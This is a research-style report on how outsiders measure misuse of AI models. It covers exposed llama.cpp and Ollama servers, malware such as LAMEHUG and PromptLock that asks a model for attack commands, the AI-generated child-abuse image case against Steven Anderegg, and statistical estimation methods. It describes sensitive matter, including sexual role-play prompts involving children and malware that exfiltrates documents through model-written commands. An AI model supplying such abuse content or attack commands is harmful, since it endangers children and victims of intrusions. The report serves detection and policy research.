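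Those 201 hosts are only about 0.1% of the total. SentinelLABS calls the count a lower bound because many servers don't disclose their instructions. A host could also run a model that someone had already modified to refuse less. But running an uncensored model isn't evidence of misuse, since a crime novelist might want one. The scans didn't show what anyone had asked the models, so they can't show how many of the 201 owners did anything harmful.

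The owners are also hard to identify. The researchers couldn't classify the network of 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. For most of the others, an outsider can learn which company provides the connection, but usually not which customer uses it.

The machine's owner may not be the person using the model. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could send spam or phishing work to open servers and leave the owners to pay for the electricity. Censys mentions anecdotal cases of this. If an investigator traces a scam to a home computer, the computer's owner may therefore be another victim.

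### What 117 servers revealed about their users

UpGuard could see more than SentinelLABS because llama.cpp has a debugging function that can display prompts. In March 2025, about 400 llama.cpp servers were open at any given time, and 117 addresses displayed prompts to anyone who requested them. The researchers read these prompts but didn't send any of their own.

Fifty of the servers showed the same stock question about quantum physics that people use to test language models, and 44 had no recorded prompt. Most of the rest contained test material such as quizzes or public documents, but three servers ran chatbots for long sexual role-plays.

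Two of these three were in frequent use. UpGuard collected their prompts once a minute for 24 hours and found 952 different messages. It grouped the messages by their first 100 characters into 108 scenarios, five of which involved sex with fictional children aged 7 to 12.

UpGuard found sexual content about children on two of 117 servers, but this is a poor guide to how often people use local models this way. On most servers the researchers saw only the latest prompt, so they could have missed abuse from the day before. On the two busy servers, they would have missed any message that appeared and disappeared between checks.

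These two servers may not have been private. Together they received about 40 new messages an hour, averaged over 24 hours, which is a lot for one or two people. UpGuard points out that many websites let users create characters for uncensored role-play, and the servers may have belonged to a small service like these.

Even the number of open servers is uncertain. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and counted 4,234 llama.cpp servers on 20 April 2025. That is more than ten times UpGuard's figure from the month before. The number is unlikely to have grown so fast. UpGuard counted servers that were open at the time, while FOFA may still list some that have gone offline. The two servers with content about children are 0.5% of UpGuard's total and 0.05% of FOFA's.

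Ollama and llama.cpp mainly run language models, so these scans provide very little evidence about people who make abuse images. Like crawls of model hubs, they also over-represent careless people.

### Malware that asks a model for instructions

Some malware sends prompts to a language model while running on a victim's computer. Analysts who obtain a copy of the malware can often read both the prompts and the model's name, because the program needs them to work. This makes the model much easier to identify than one used to produce a picture or an email.

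On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, learned of emails sent to government offices, supposedly by a ministry representative. The attachment contained a program now called LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the program sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for writing code, and ran the commands the model returned. The commands collected information about the computer and copied documents for the attackers.

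MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes LAMEHUG as the first known malware to use a language model in this way. It was discovered because someone reported suspicious emails, not because it used AI. Analysts found the prompts when they examined the attachment.

Although LAMEHUG used an open-weight model, it reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so it is also not an example of local use. The service's operator could in principle have logged every request.

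CERT-UA links the attack to the hacking group APT28 with moderate confidence. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, says that Russian special services control the group. MITRE's entry attributes the malware to APT28 without mentioning that CERT-UA's confidence is moderate, so a reader who sees only that entry would think the evidence is stronger than it is.

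A second program, PromptLock, did use a local model. ESET (2025), a security company, found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. PromptLock used Ollama to run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which wrote small scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. ESET called PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them.

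The program turned out to be academic research rather than the work of criminals. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that a doctoral student and his colleagues had built it to show what language models could do in an attack. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing and, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, hadn't clearly marked it as academic work.

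Accounts differ on how badly ESET had misjudged PromptLock. iTnews reports that the company took it for working ransomware from malicious actors. But according to CyberScoop, ESET said at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, and that it knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded it. CyberScoop's account seems more accurate, since ESET's own article also says that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack. ESET had understood what the program did, but couldn't determine from the code who had written it or why.

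A count of AI misuse cases based on malware samples could easily have included PromptLock. LAMEHUG is much better evidence of misuse because the attackers sent it to real targets. A sample with no known victim shows only that someone built the program, and the builder may be a criminal, a student or another security company.

Analysts can recognise AI in this way only if the malware calls a model while it runs. If a programmer used a local model only to help write the code, the finished program doesn't need the model and contains no prompts to read. The code's style may still give an analyst some reason to suspect AI.

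### What led police to a laptop in Wisconsin

A seized computer can reveal almost as much about someone's use of a model as a provider's logs would. Police may find the model, its add-ons, saved prompts and thousands of pictures, but they first need a reason to search the computer.

The case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is one of the best documented. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) alleges that in October 2023 an Instagram user sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a 15-year-old boy and told the boy he had made them with Stable Diffusion. According to the brief, Instagram reported the messages to NCMEC, which passed two reports to police in Wisconsin.

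The police obtained the contents of the account with a warrant and used information from Instagram to connect it to Anderegg's home. They searched the house in February 2024 and seized a laptop on which he had installed Stable Diffusion and several add-ons. It held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, of which hundreds or possibly thousands showed sexualised children. It also contained evidence of the prompts, so police didn't need a watermark to argue that he had made the images himself.

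Instagram had reported messages from a single day. Prosecutors write that Anderegg was "only caught because Instagram detected and reported" them, and that if the messages had been end-to-end encrypted, probably nobody except the boy would have known. The prosecutors wanted a judge to keep him in custody, so they had reason to stress how easily he could escape notice. Still, nothing in their account suggests that the police would otherwise have found the pictures.

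Police had searched the same house in 2020, after someone used its internet connection to request known abuse files. They brought no charges. Stable Diffusion had not yet been publicly released, so the search couldn't have found it. But such a search might also reveal private use, because police looking for real abuse images may find generated ones on the same computer.

In an Alaskan case reported by Court Watch, a news site that follows court records, a man who had given investigators a tip was arrested after they reviewed his devices and found AI-generated images. They had also found hard drives hidden in a vent.

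Cases like these can give a misleading idea of how people use local models. Suppose 1,000 people make abuse images at home and 100 of them send some to others. Police trace 20 of those 100 through their messages and find five of the other 900 during unrelated investigations. Of the 25 people caught, 80% had shared images, compared with 10% of the whole group. A researcher who studied only the seized computers would conclude that most people who make these images share them.

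The law also affects which private collections police can search for. A lower court had dismissed the charge that Anderegg possessed the images, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects people who keep obscene material in their own homes. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, agreed in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), though it had misgivings about applying old precedents to current image models. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

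The ruling is narrow. According to the opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the government conceded that the images in the charges don't show any actual child. The ruling doesn't change the Supreme Court's position that states may punish people for possessing abuse images of real children at home. But a tip that someone merely keeps pictures of invented children may now be a weaker reason for a search in the states this court covers. Police would probably need evidence that the person had made or shared the pictures, which they are unlikely to have if he works alone and offline.

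Leaks sometimes expose private collections without a search. An article copied in the AI Incident Database describes a South Korean image-generator company that left thousands of pictures, including AI-generated child abuse images, in an open database. The company shut the site down after WIRED contacted it. The service was hosted, so one mistake exposed pictures from many users. A similar mistake on a home computer would normally expose only one person's pictures, and a journalist would be much less likely to find them.

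### Advice that leaves nothing to find

A model can also help someone cause harm without producing a picture, email or program that others could find later. A burglar could ask for help with a plan, a hacker could use a model to organise public information about a company before attacking it, and someone else could ask about dangerous chemicals or germs. Each of them gets information they can act on without passing it to anyone.

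If the user does act, outsiders may see a break-in or a purchase, but these look much the same whether the idea came from a model, a textbook or a friend. SentinelLABS notes that providers of hosted models have reported criminal and state-backed groups using their models for phishing, disinformation and network attacks. Nobody can write such a report when people use a downloaded model for the same work.

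Police may later find the conversation on a seized computer. This would show that the person asked a model for help, but not that the help made a difference. He may have known the answer already, or the model's answer may have been wrong. To judge whether the help mattered, investigators would have to compare the model's advice with what he did and with what he had read elsewhere.

An order for synthetic DNA is one of the few points at which an outsider might notice work on a biological weapon. Laboratories can buy DNA made to order, and many suppliers screen these orders. They compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. If an order raises concern, the supplier can question the customer, refuse the order or contact the authorities.

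A DNA supplier sees a sequence, a name, an address and a payment. The order doesn't show whether the customer chose the sequence using a local model, a hosted model or no model. A flagged order may also be legitimate, such as one from a vaccine laboratory. The number of flagged orders therefore doesn't measure AI misuse, and it could rise simply because biologists were ordering more DNA.

A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops it regardless of where the customer got the idea, so not knowing whether an AI model was involved matters less for preventing harm than for measuring it. But screening orders can't detect someone who asks a model for biological advice and never places an order, or whose plan doesn't require synthetic DNA.

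Serious attacks are too rare for changes in their number to be a good measure of AI's effect. Suppose a country averages 50 deliberate poisonings a year, and a new open-weight model raises the average to 55. If the cases are independent, the yearly number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Even without the model, the number would be between 43 and 57 in roughly seven years out of ten.

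One year with 55 cases would therefore show nothing. The researchers could compare several years before and after the model's release. With n years on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√((50 + 55) ÷ n)

After 16 years the standard error is about 2.6, so an increase of 5 would be nearly twice that, which is about the usual minimum for ruling out chance. The researchers would need 32 years of data in total, and policing, the population and the models would all have changed in that time. Even then, they would know only that poisonings had become more common, not whether any poisoner had used a model.

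## Can the routes be combined to estimate how much misuse there is?

Two incomplete lists of the same thing can give an idea of how much both miss. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) illustrates this with fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100. If 20 of these have a mark, the first catch probably took about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond has about 500.

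Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, or multiple systems estimation when they use more than two lists. If one list has a cases, the other has b, and m cases are on both, then

estimated total = a × b ÷ m

### Estimating the number of nudify sites

Lakatos and Mantzarlis listed 85 nudify sites, and ISD listed 181. With two invented overlaps, the formula gives very different totals:

| Sites on both lists | Different sites found | Estimated total | Sites on neither list |
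|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 206 | 256 | 50 |
| 30 | 236 | 513 | 277 |

These totals are right only if several assumptions hold. *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Population Size Estimation from Multi-List Data* (Schaller, Titman and McCrea, 2026) names three: the population doesn't change, each member has the same chance of being on a given list, and researchers match the lists perfectly. If there are only two lists, they must also be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a site's chance of being on the other. All four assumptions are doubtful for nudify sites.

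Lakatos and Mantzarlis studied the sites in 2025 and ISD compiled its list in March 2026, so the population changed between the two counts. Suppose there were 256 sites at both times, but new sites had replaced half of the old ones. The overlap would then fall from 60 to 30, and the formula would give 513 sites, twice the number that existed at either time. Sites may well disappear this quickly. When ISD ran an automatic check in the month it compiled its list, 27 of its 181 sites were unreachable or blocked the check.

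Well-known sites are also easier to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 500 sites, 100 well known and 400 obscure. One team finds 60 well-known sites and 25 obscure ones, and the other finds 90 well-known sites and 91 obscure ones. If the teams search independently, they should have about 54 well-known sites and six obscure ones in common. The overlap is again 60, so the formula gives 256, about half the true number. This error is likely here because ISD found many of its sites through Google, Bing and Yahoo, which other researchers can use too. If a team starts from an earlier team's published list, the overlap is even larger and the estimate even lower.

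Matching sites across the two lists is difficult because nudify services change their addresses. If researchers fail to recognise ten of the 60 shared sites, the estimate rises from 256 to 308. The lists also use different definitions, since ISD included face-swap sites and general image editors. If Lakatos and Mantzarlis would have excluded 60 of ISD's sites by definition, only 121 would be comparable, and the estimate would fall to 171.

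Some of these errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, and two lists alone can't show which matter most.

Different detection routes are even harder to combine, because they rarely count the same thing. The IWF counts images, Similarweb estimates website visits and helplines count people. Even two services that both count victims may be unable to tell which victims they have both counted, since children can use Report Remove without giving a name.

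Being on some lists also affects whether a person can appear on others. Schaller and colleagues discuss lists that record people as they leave the population, such as death registers. Arrests have a similar effect because someone in custody can't post on a forum, so researchers who compare arrests with later forum posts will find too little overlap and overestimate the number of offenders. Silverman, in *Modern Slavery Research*, describes a related problem in ongoing work with Rowland Seymour to estimate how many devices people use for online child sexual exploitation. Internet addresses in reports to government agencies drop in and out of use, so the researchers are developing a method that allows for this.

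### Britain's estimate of modern slavery

Researchers have used overlapping lists to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery, which includes human trafficking and forced labour. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, started with 2,744 potential victims known to the authorities in 2013. He sorted them into five lists by the source of the information: local authorities, non-governmental organizations, the police, other government bodies and the public. Only 221 people, or 8%, were on more than one list.

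The simple formula gives wildly different results for different pairs of these lists:

| Lists compared | Victims on each list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs and police | 567 and 1,169 | 68 | 9,700 |
| Police and public | 1,169 and 336 | 11 | 35,700 |
| NGOs and public | 567 and 336 | 1 | 190,500 |

Silverman notes that reports from the public often lack details, which may be why so few of them match other records. With more than two lists, a statistical model can allow for pairs of lists that overlap unusually often or rarely. Silverman did this for six of the ten pairs and estimated about 11,300 victims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9,900 to 13,000. He called the results tentative.

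Even with more lists, researchers have to make assumptions about people who are on none of them. With three lists, researchers can measure how strongly the first two are linked among people on the third. They have to assume the link is equally strong among everyone else, including people nobody has found. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) explains that the observed data provide no information about whether such an assumption is true.

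In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) tested the British method on 10,000 artificial data sets in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. The average estimate was 12,193, and only 39.1% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number. The main cause was that the method used the same data to choose which pairs to adjust for and to calculate the interval, without allowing for the uncertainty in that choice.

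They also fitted other models to the real data:

| Links between lists included in the model | Estimated victims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected pairs, as in the British estimate | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pairs | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Nine pairs and two groups of three | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

The first and third intervals don't overlap, and standard tests give conflicting results about which of these two models fits better. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose.

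Six supporters of the method, including Kevin Bales, who co-wrote the 2015 version of the British estimate, replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Their arguments appear in the critics' answer, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). The supporters said that no reliable method had existed before, and that the criticism would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling". They also objected to the artificial data, which included links between lists that had proved too weak to matter in the British model. The critics answered that a sound method should work with or without those links.

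Silverman and others have since developed a way to widen the interval to allow for the choice of model, which gives 9,300 to 14,300 for the British data. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help if the model wrongly leaves out links among three lists. The critics seem right that these data are too sparse to settle the question.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, recommended in March 2020 against repeating the 2014 method, partly because the data sources had changed. In ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), Silverman wrote that his work had been "always tentative". Other researchers still support the general approach. Researchers who reviewed possible methods in Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK* write in Policing Insight that the best options are overlapping lists or a combination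 of sampling and careful surveys.

The British data make it plausible that thousands of victims went unseen, but they don't justify a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000. The nudify lists are even weaker evidence, because there are only two and they date from different years.

### Using a survey to scale up a count

Researchers can also scale up a known number of reports with a survey that asks victims whether they reported:

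estimated victims = victims who reported ÷ share of surveyed victims who say they reported

Suppose 500 people report fake nudes to a helpline in a year. A survey finds 40 victims, and four of them, or 10%, say they contacted that helpline. The estimate is 500 ÷ 0.10 = 5,000 victims. But with only 40 victims surveyed, the true share who contact it could easily be anywhere from 3% to 24%, so the estimate ranges from about 2,100 to 17,000.

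The survey and the helpline also have to cover the same people, period and kind of harm. The helpline must count someone who contacts it three times as one person. Survey questions have to name the helpline, because a victim who says she "reported it" may mean she told a teacher. Researchers can't use the helpline's own clients to estimate the share of victims who contact it, because these people have already sought help.

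A large enough survey can estimate the number of victims without using reports, though results vary. Lakatos and Mantzarlis cite a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. Thorn's figure for American teenagers was 4%. The countries, age groups and questions differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in how many people are targeted.

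### Three million images from a sample of 20,000

Misuse is much easier to estimate when a model's outputs are public. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs with the chatbot Grok, which posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

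CCDH used AI to help classify the sample, labelled 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, and scaled this up to 3,002,712 images, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. For a random sample this large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point, or only about 30,000 images either way.

Classification is a larger source of uncertainty. If the software wrongly labelled 5% of all the images as sexualised, the total would be about 230,000 too high. The definition was also broad enough to include people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have altered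 pictures of themselves, so it is wrong to describe all three million images as non-consensual.

The estimate for images of children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives about 23,000, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the classifier also wrongly put one in 400 of the sampled images in this category, about half of the 100 would be errors. Because the category is so rare, the estimate's reliability depends heavily on whether people checked these images.

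A separate New York Times analysis found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate is higher, at about 273,000 a day, but it also includes images of men and children. The two results are close enough to make the general scale believable.

Someone who searched only for requests would have estimated much less misuse. ISD counted 428,000 requests to Grok over five months, one-seventh of the number of images CCDH estimated for 11 days. ISD's keywords probably missed many requests, and CCDH's broad definition included images that nobody had requested in those terms.

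Even CCDH's estimate leaves out images that people made with Grok but never posted on X. For models that people run at home, outsiders have no complete collection of outputs to sample.

### People with no chance of being on a list

Suppose 600 people trade AI-made abuse images on forums. Researchers identify 120 of them, police independently identify 60, and 12 are on both lists. The formula gives 120 × 60 ÷ 12 = 600, the correct number of people trading on the forums. But the estimate would still be 600 if another 400 or 40,000 people made such images and never shared them. Adding a third list doesn't help if it also contains only people who share.

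Police occasionally find a private user while investigating something else, but nobody knows how likely they are to find one, so researchers can't use these cases to estimate a total. An anonymous survey could also reach some private users, since 2% of teenagers told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes. But it would miss those who would never admit to a crime, and police lists usually miss them too.

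### What the lists can still tell us

Outsiders can often establish a minimum without assuming that their lists are independent. ISD's 181 sites and the 85 from Lakatos and Mantzarlis include at least 181 different addresses, even if every site on the shorter list is also on the longer one. A minimum is reliable only if the entries have been checked carefully. Amazon's reports of suspected abuse images in its training data would have been a very unreliable minimum, because nearly all of them were false alarms.

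Whitehead and colleagues suggest comparing the number of known victims over time instead of estimating how many are unseen. This works if the share of cases that investigators find stays about the same, even if nobody knows what that share is. Using the same search for both months, ISD counted over 33,000 posts making requests to Grok in February 2026 and over 15,000 in March. This is reasonable evidence that public requests fell, unless users changed their wording. Helpline calls are harder to interpret. ONS's *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) reports that calls and submissions to the Modern Slavery Helpline rose by 68% in a year, but greater awareness could have caused much of that increase.

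The cases on a list can also show who is most affected, as long as some victims aren't much easier to find than others. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images that IWF assessed in 2025. If girls and boys really appeared equally often, images of girls would have to be about 32 times as easy to find. A difference that large is hard to believe for images on public websites, so most of those images almost certainly show girls. It is more plausible if we also count the fakes that blackmailers send privately to boys.

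## Who may look, and what happens when findings are acted on?

Outsiders can only count material they may lawfully view. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) can assess child abuse images because it may lawfully view them, but most university researchers may not.

### When testing a model is a crime

The IWF's permission covers pictures that other people have made, but not tests of a model that could create new ones. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the risk of prosecution has even kept developers from testing their own models.

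Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem by letting the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explained that this "technology testing defence" would also cover non-consensual intimate images, extreme pornography and advice on grooming children.

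The section came into force in late June 2026, two months after the Act passed, but Mai and colleagues report that it was still not operational in November. The government must first make regulations on who may test and under what conditions. A UK Government policy paper says the regulations may include a fine for authorised testers who seriously breach their safety conditions.

The same Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a tool intended to generate CSAM, with a prison sentence of up to five years. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says this targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not the developers of general models. The section *Purported intimate image generators* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images.

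Investigators who keep a suspected CSAM model have a defence if they can prove they were preventing, detecting or investigating crime. Few universities would want to rely on this defence in court. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences.

Neither generator offence takes effect automatically, because the Act lets the government set the date. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) noted in July that only some of the Act was in force. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions to learn from. They expect future cases to depend on evidence of intent, such as how someone advertised a model. Crawlers of hubs and marketplaces collect this kind of evidence.

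The United States has no comparable testing exemption in federal or state law. Tennessee also makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed to create CSAM, so a researcher who keeps such a model could be prosecuted. Researchers therefore test their detectors on legal substitutes, such as adult pornography or ordinary pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on these may not do as well on real abuse models, because offenders may train theirs differently.

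The 2026 Act will let border officers search devices that researchers can't. If officers reasonably suspect that a traveller's phone or laptop contains abuse images, they can make the traveller unlock it. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares the files with images already known to police. The scan would miss a newly generated image, but a traveller who refuses to unlock the device without good reason faces arrest and a full search of it, which might find one.

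### What researchers choose not to collect

Websites' rules also limit research. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked that one site's terms didn't forbid automatic collection, then registered an account to read a hidden section. They downloaded no images or videos. ISD could study only the public posts that platforms made available through their APIs, so a platform that restricts its API can make misuse harder to measure without reducing it.

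Legal permission doesn't protect analysts from the effects of viewing abuse. ISD kept none of the intimate images it came across, partly to limit its staff's exposure and partly to avoid harming the people in them again. This caution can cause analysts to miss evidence. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 opening posts on a 4chan board from the text alone and judged 86% to be requests for synthetic sexual images of real people, but they acknowledge that they may have missed clues in the pictures.

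Researchers also have to decide whether to name the sites they study. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro withheld two names because publicity could bring the sites new users. They published their data without the names and offered to consider requests from other researchers after checking their identity and purpose. Readers can therefore repeat the calculations but can't easily check the sites.

### Should researchers publish a detector?

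Keeping a detection method secret prevents independent checks and limits its use to a few hubs, but publishing it lets offenders learn what to change.

Suppose ten hubs each host 100 LoRAs made for abuse, and one hub uses a secret detector that finds 90 of its 100. After the detector is published, offenders adapt and its detection rate falls to 40%. At that rate, all ten hubs using it would find 400 LoRAs, but two hubs would find only 80, fewer than the one hub found before publication. Whether to publish therefore depends on how many hubs will use the method as well as on how quickly offenders adapt.

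Mai and colleagues distinguish between describing tricks that offenders already use widely, which adds little risk, and inventing new ones to test a detector. Africa and colleagues invented new tricks when they studied LoRA weights, and withheld the details. Researchers could also share a detector only with vetted organisations, but they would need someone to vet them.

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker and delays publication until the maker has fixed it. This works because most makers want to fix their products. The operator of a nudify service has the opposite interest. If ISD told an operator that it had linked his sites by their identical icons, he could change the icons.

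Mai and colleagues add that AI misuse has no coordinating body like those that pass on reports of software flaws. Researchers can still notify a hosting company, app store or payment provider. These companies may also earn money from the abuse, but it is rarely their main business, so they have more to lose from keeping the customer.

### Civitai's ban on real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt published their count of nearly 35,000 deepfake models on 7 May 2025. Later that month, Civitai announced it would remove all models of identifiable people. An amendment to the researchers' press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, says the removal would cover every model in the study.

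The study was probably less decisive than the order of events makes it look. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) dates Civitai's rule against real people's likenesses to April, before the study appeared. Civitai also announced a pause in card payments on 23 May, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe such a withdrawal by mainstream payment companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had just become law. The study may have added to the pressure, but this sequence doesn't show that it caused the ban.

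The ban made it harder to find a ready-made model of a celebrity on Civitai. But copies remained elsewhere, and offenders can easily make new models. According to Hawkins and colleagues, someone can train one in 15 minutes on a home computer with as few as 20 pictures of the target.

Such a ban is hard to enforce when a model has a vague name. If a woman suspects that a model makes nude pictures of her, the hub could run it and compare its output with her photograph, but that might create the images she wants to prevent. Mai and colleagues suggest comparing her photograph with the model's weights instead, though nobody has developed a reliable way to do this.

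### Did the closure of MrDeepFakes reduce abuse?

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. Its operators said that an unnamed "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service and that they had lost data. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed that this caused the withdrawal. In *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*, SWGfL called the closure a milestone, but only a small part of what needed to be done.

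Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined what happened on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They treated the House vote and the closure as a single event. For each section with synthetic sexual images, they built a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, chosen to closely match that section's activity before the event.

Suppose a deepfake section's weekly posts had always equalled 60% of those in one ordinary section plus 40% of those in another. If the ordinary sections now have 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, the control predicts 800 for the deepfake section. If the deepfake section has 1,100, the gap is 300.

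To see how unusual a gap was, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had affected it instead. They ranked all the sections by how much worse the prediction became after the event. The p-value is the rank divided by the number of sections.

| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
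| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.04 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.04 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.02 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.02 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.54 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.17 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved instead of stopping. The figures clearly show no general decline on these sites, but they are weaker evidence that the closure or the vote caused the increases. Posting on Website A had begun to rise in mid-March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, whose first deadline for websites fell on 16 March.

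4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its users were just returning when the House voted. The 4chan comparison had only ten sections, so its p-value couldn't have been lower than 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label can also include pictures of invented people, and users may have changed how they label their posts.

AI image and video tools were also improving during these months, which could have increased AI posts even without any closure or new law. A control built from ordinary pornography wouldn't reflect that effect.

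The increase also seems too large to have come only from people who had left MrDeepFakes. That site had 48,734 posts by late 2023, an average of fewer than 200 a week since it opened in 2018. Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepFakes may have become busier by 2025, and people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere. But at least some of the increase was probably new activity.

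The researchers didn't trace individual users between sites. Ding and colleagues argue that service providers could shut down smaller nudify sites just as effectively. This would take those services offline, just as closing MrDeepFakes removed its videos, which matters to the women in them. But the figures from the other three sites give little reason to expect less abuse overall.

### What happens after a removal request

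The study's data end more than seven months before May 2026, when the TAKE IT DOWN Act began requiring sites to remove images within 48 hours, so they can't show whether that requirement works. The findings from the three sites do suggest that it may work best on sites that already cooperate. Website B seems to comply with most removal requests. Website A offers no formal way to make them and, as far as the researchers know, ignores the ones it gets. Posts on 4chan disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a request.

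Ding and colleagues point out that victims still have to find the images and report them, and that the federal law does nothing to stop people from making more. By contrast, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. Ten of the sites have since shut down, which stopped them from making new images, though their customers could go to another service.

App stores have acted too, though slowly. In March 2026, nudify apps were still easy to find in Apple's and Google's stores, months after other researchers had reported them. ISD found none in its June searches and concluded that both companies had taken action.

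### Choosing where to intervene

A finding is most useful if it identifies a company that can do something about it:

| What outsiders find | Who can act | Possible safeguard | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LoRA made to undress a real person | Model hub | Remove it and block the same file | Altered files and other hubs |
| A nudify service that takes card payments | Payment provider | Close the seller's account | Cryptocurrency and other payment routes |
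| A search for "undress app" that leads to nudify sites | Search engine | Lower or remove the results and show a warning | Visitors who know the address |
| Many abuse images from one model family | Developer | Improve safeguards before the next release | Copies of the old version |

In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies asking for changes like these. Ding and colleagues cite an audit that found nudify services within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing. About a quarter of visits to the most popular nudify sites came from search, so changing the results could reduce traffic to them.

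Some payments also pass through the app stores. ISD found that most Telegram bots for making synthetic intimate images accept Telegram Stars, a credit that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. The two companies may still handle some of this money even after they remove every nudify app.

A developer can do the least about a model it has already published. If there is evidence that offenders prefer a certain model, the developer can change the next release, for instance by removing sexual images from the training data. This helps only if people switch to the new version. Ding and colleagues note that some models can generate CSAM even after such filtering.

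### Losing a place to watch

When a site closes, investigators lose a source of information. Researchers could once count the requests on MrDeepFakes, read buyers' reasons and compare prices. If the same people now arrange deals in private messages, outsiders will see less even if nothing else has changed. Police could also lose evidence. If the site's operators really did lose data, it may have included records that could identify buyers and sellers.

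Civitai's ban similarly made research harder. Hawkins and colleagues easily found models of celebrities because uploaders had labelled them. Uploaders who want to evade the ban will leave out the label and the person's name, so repeating the search would find fewer models even if just as many remained.

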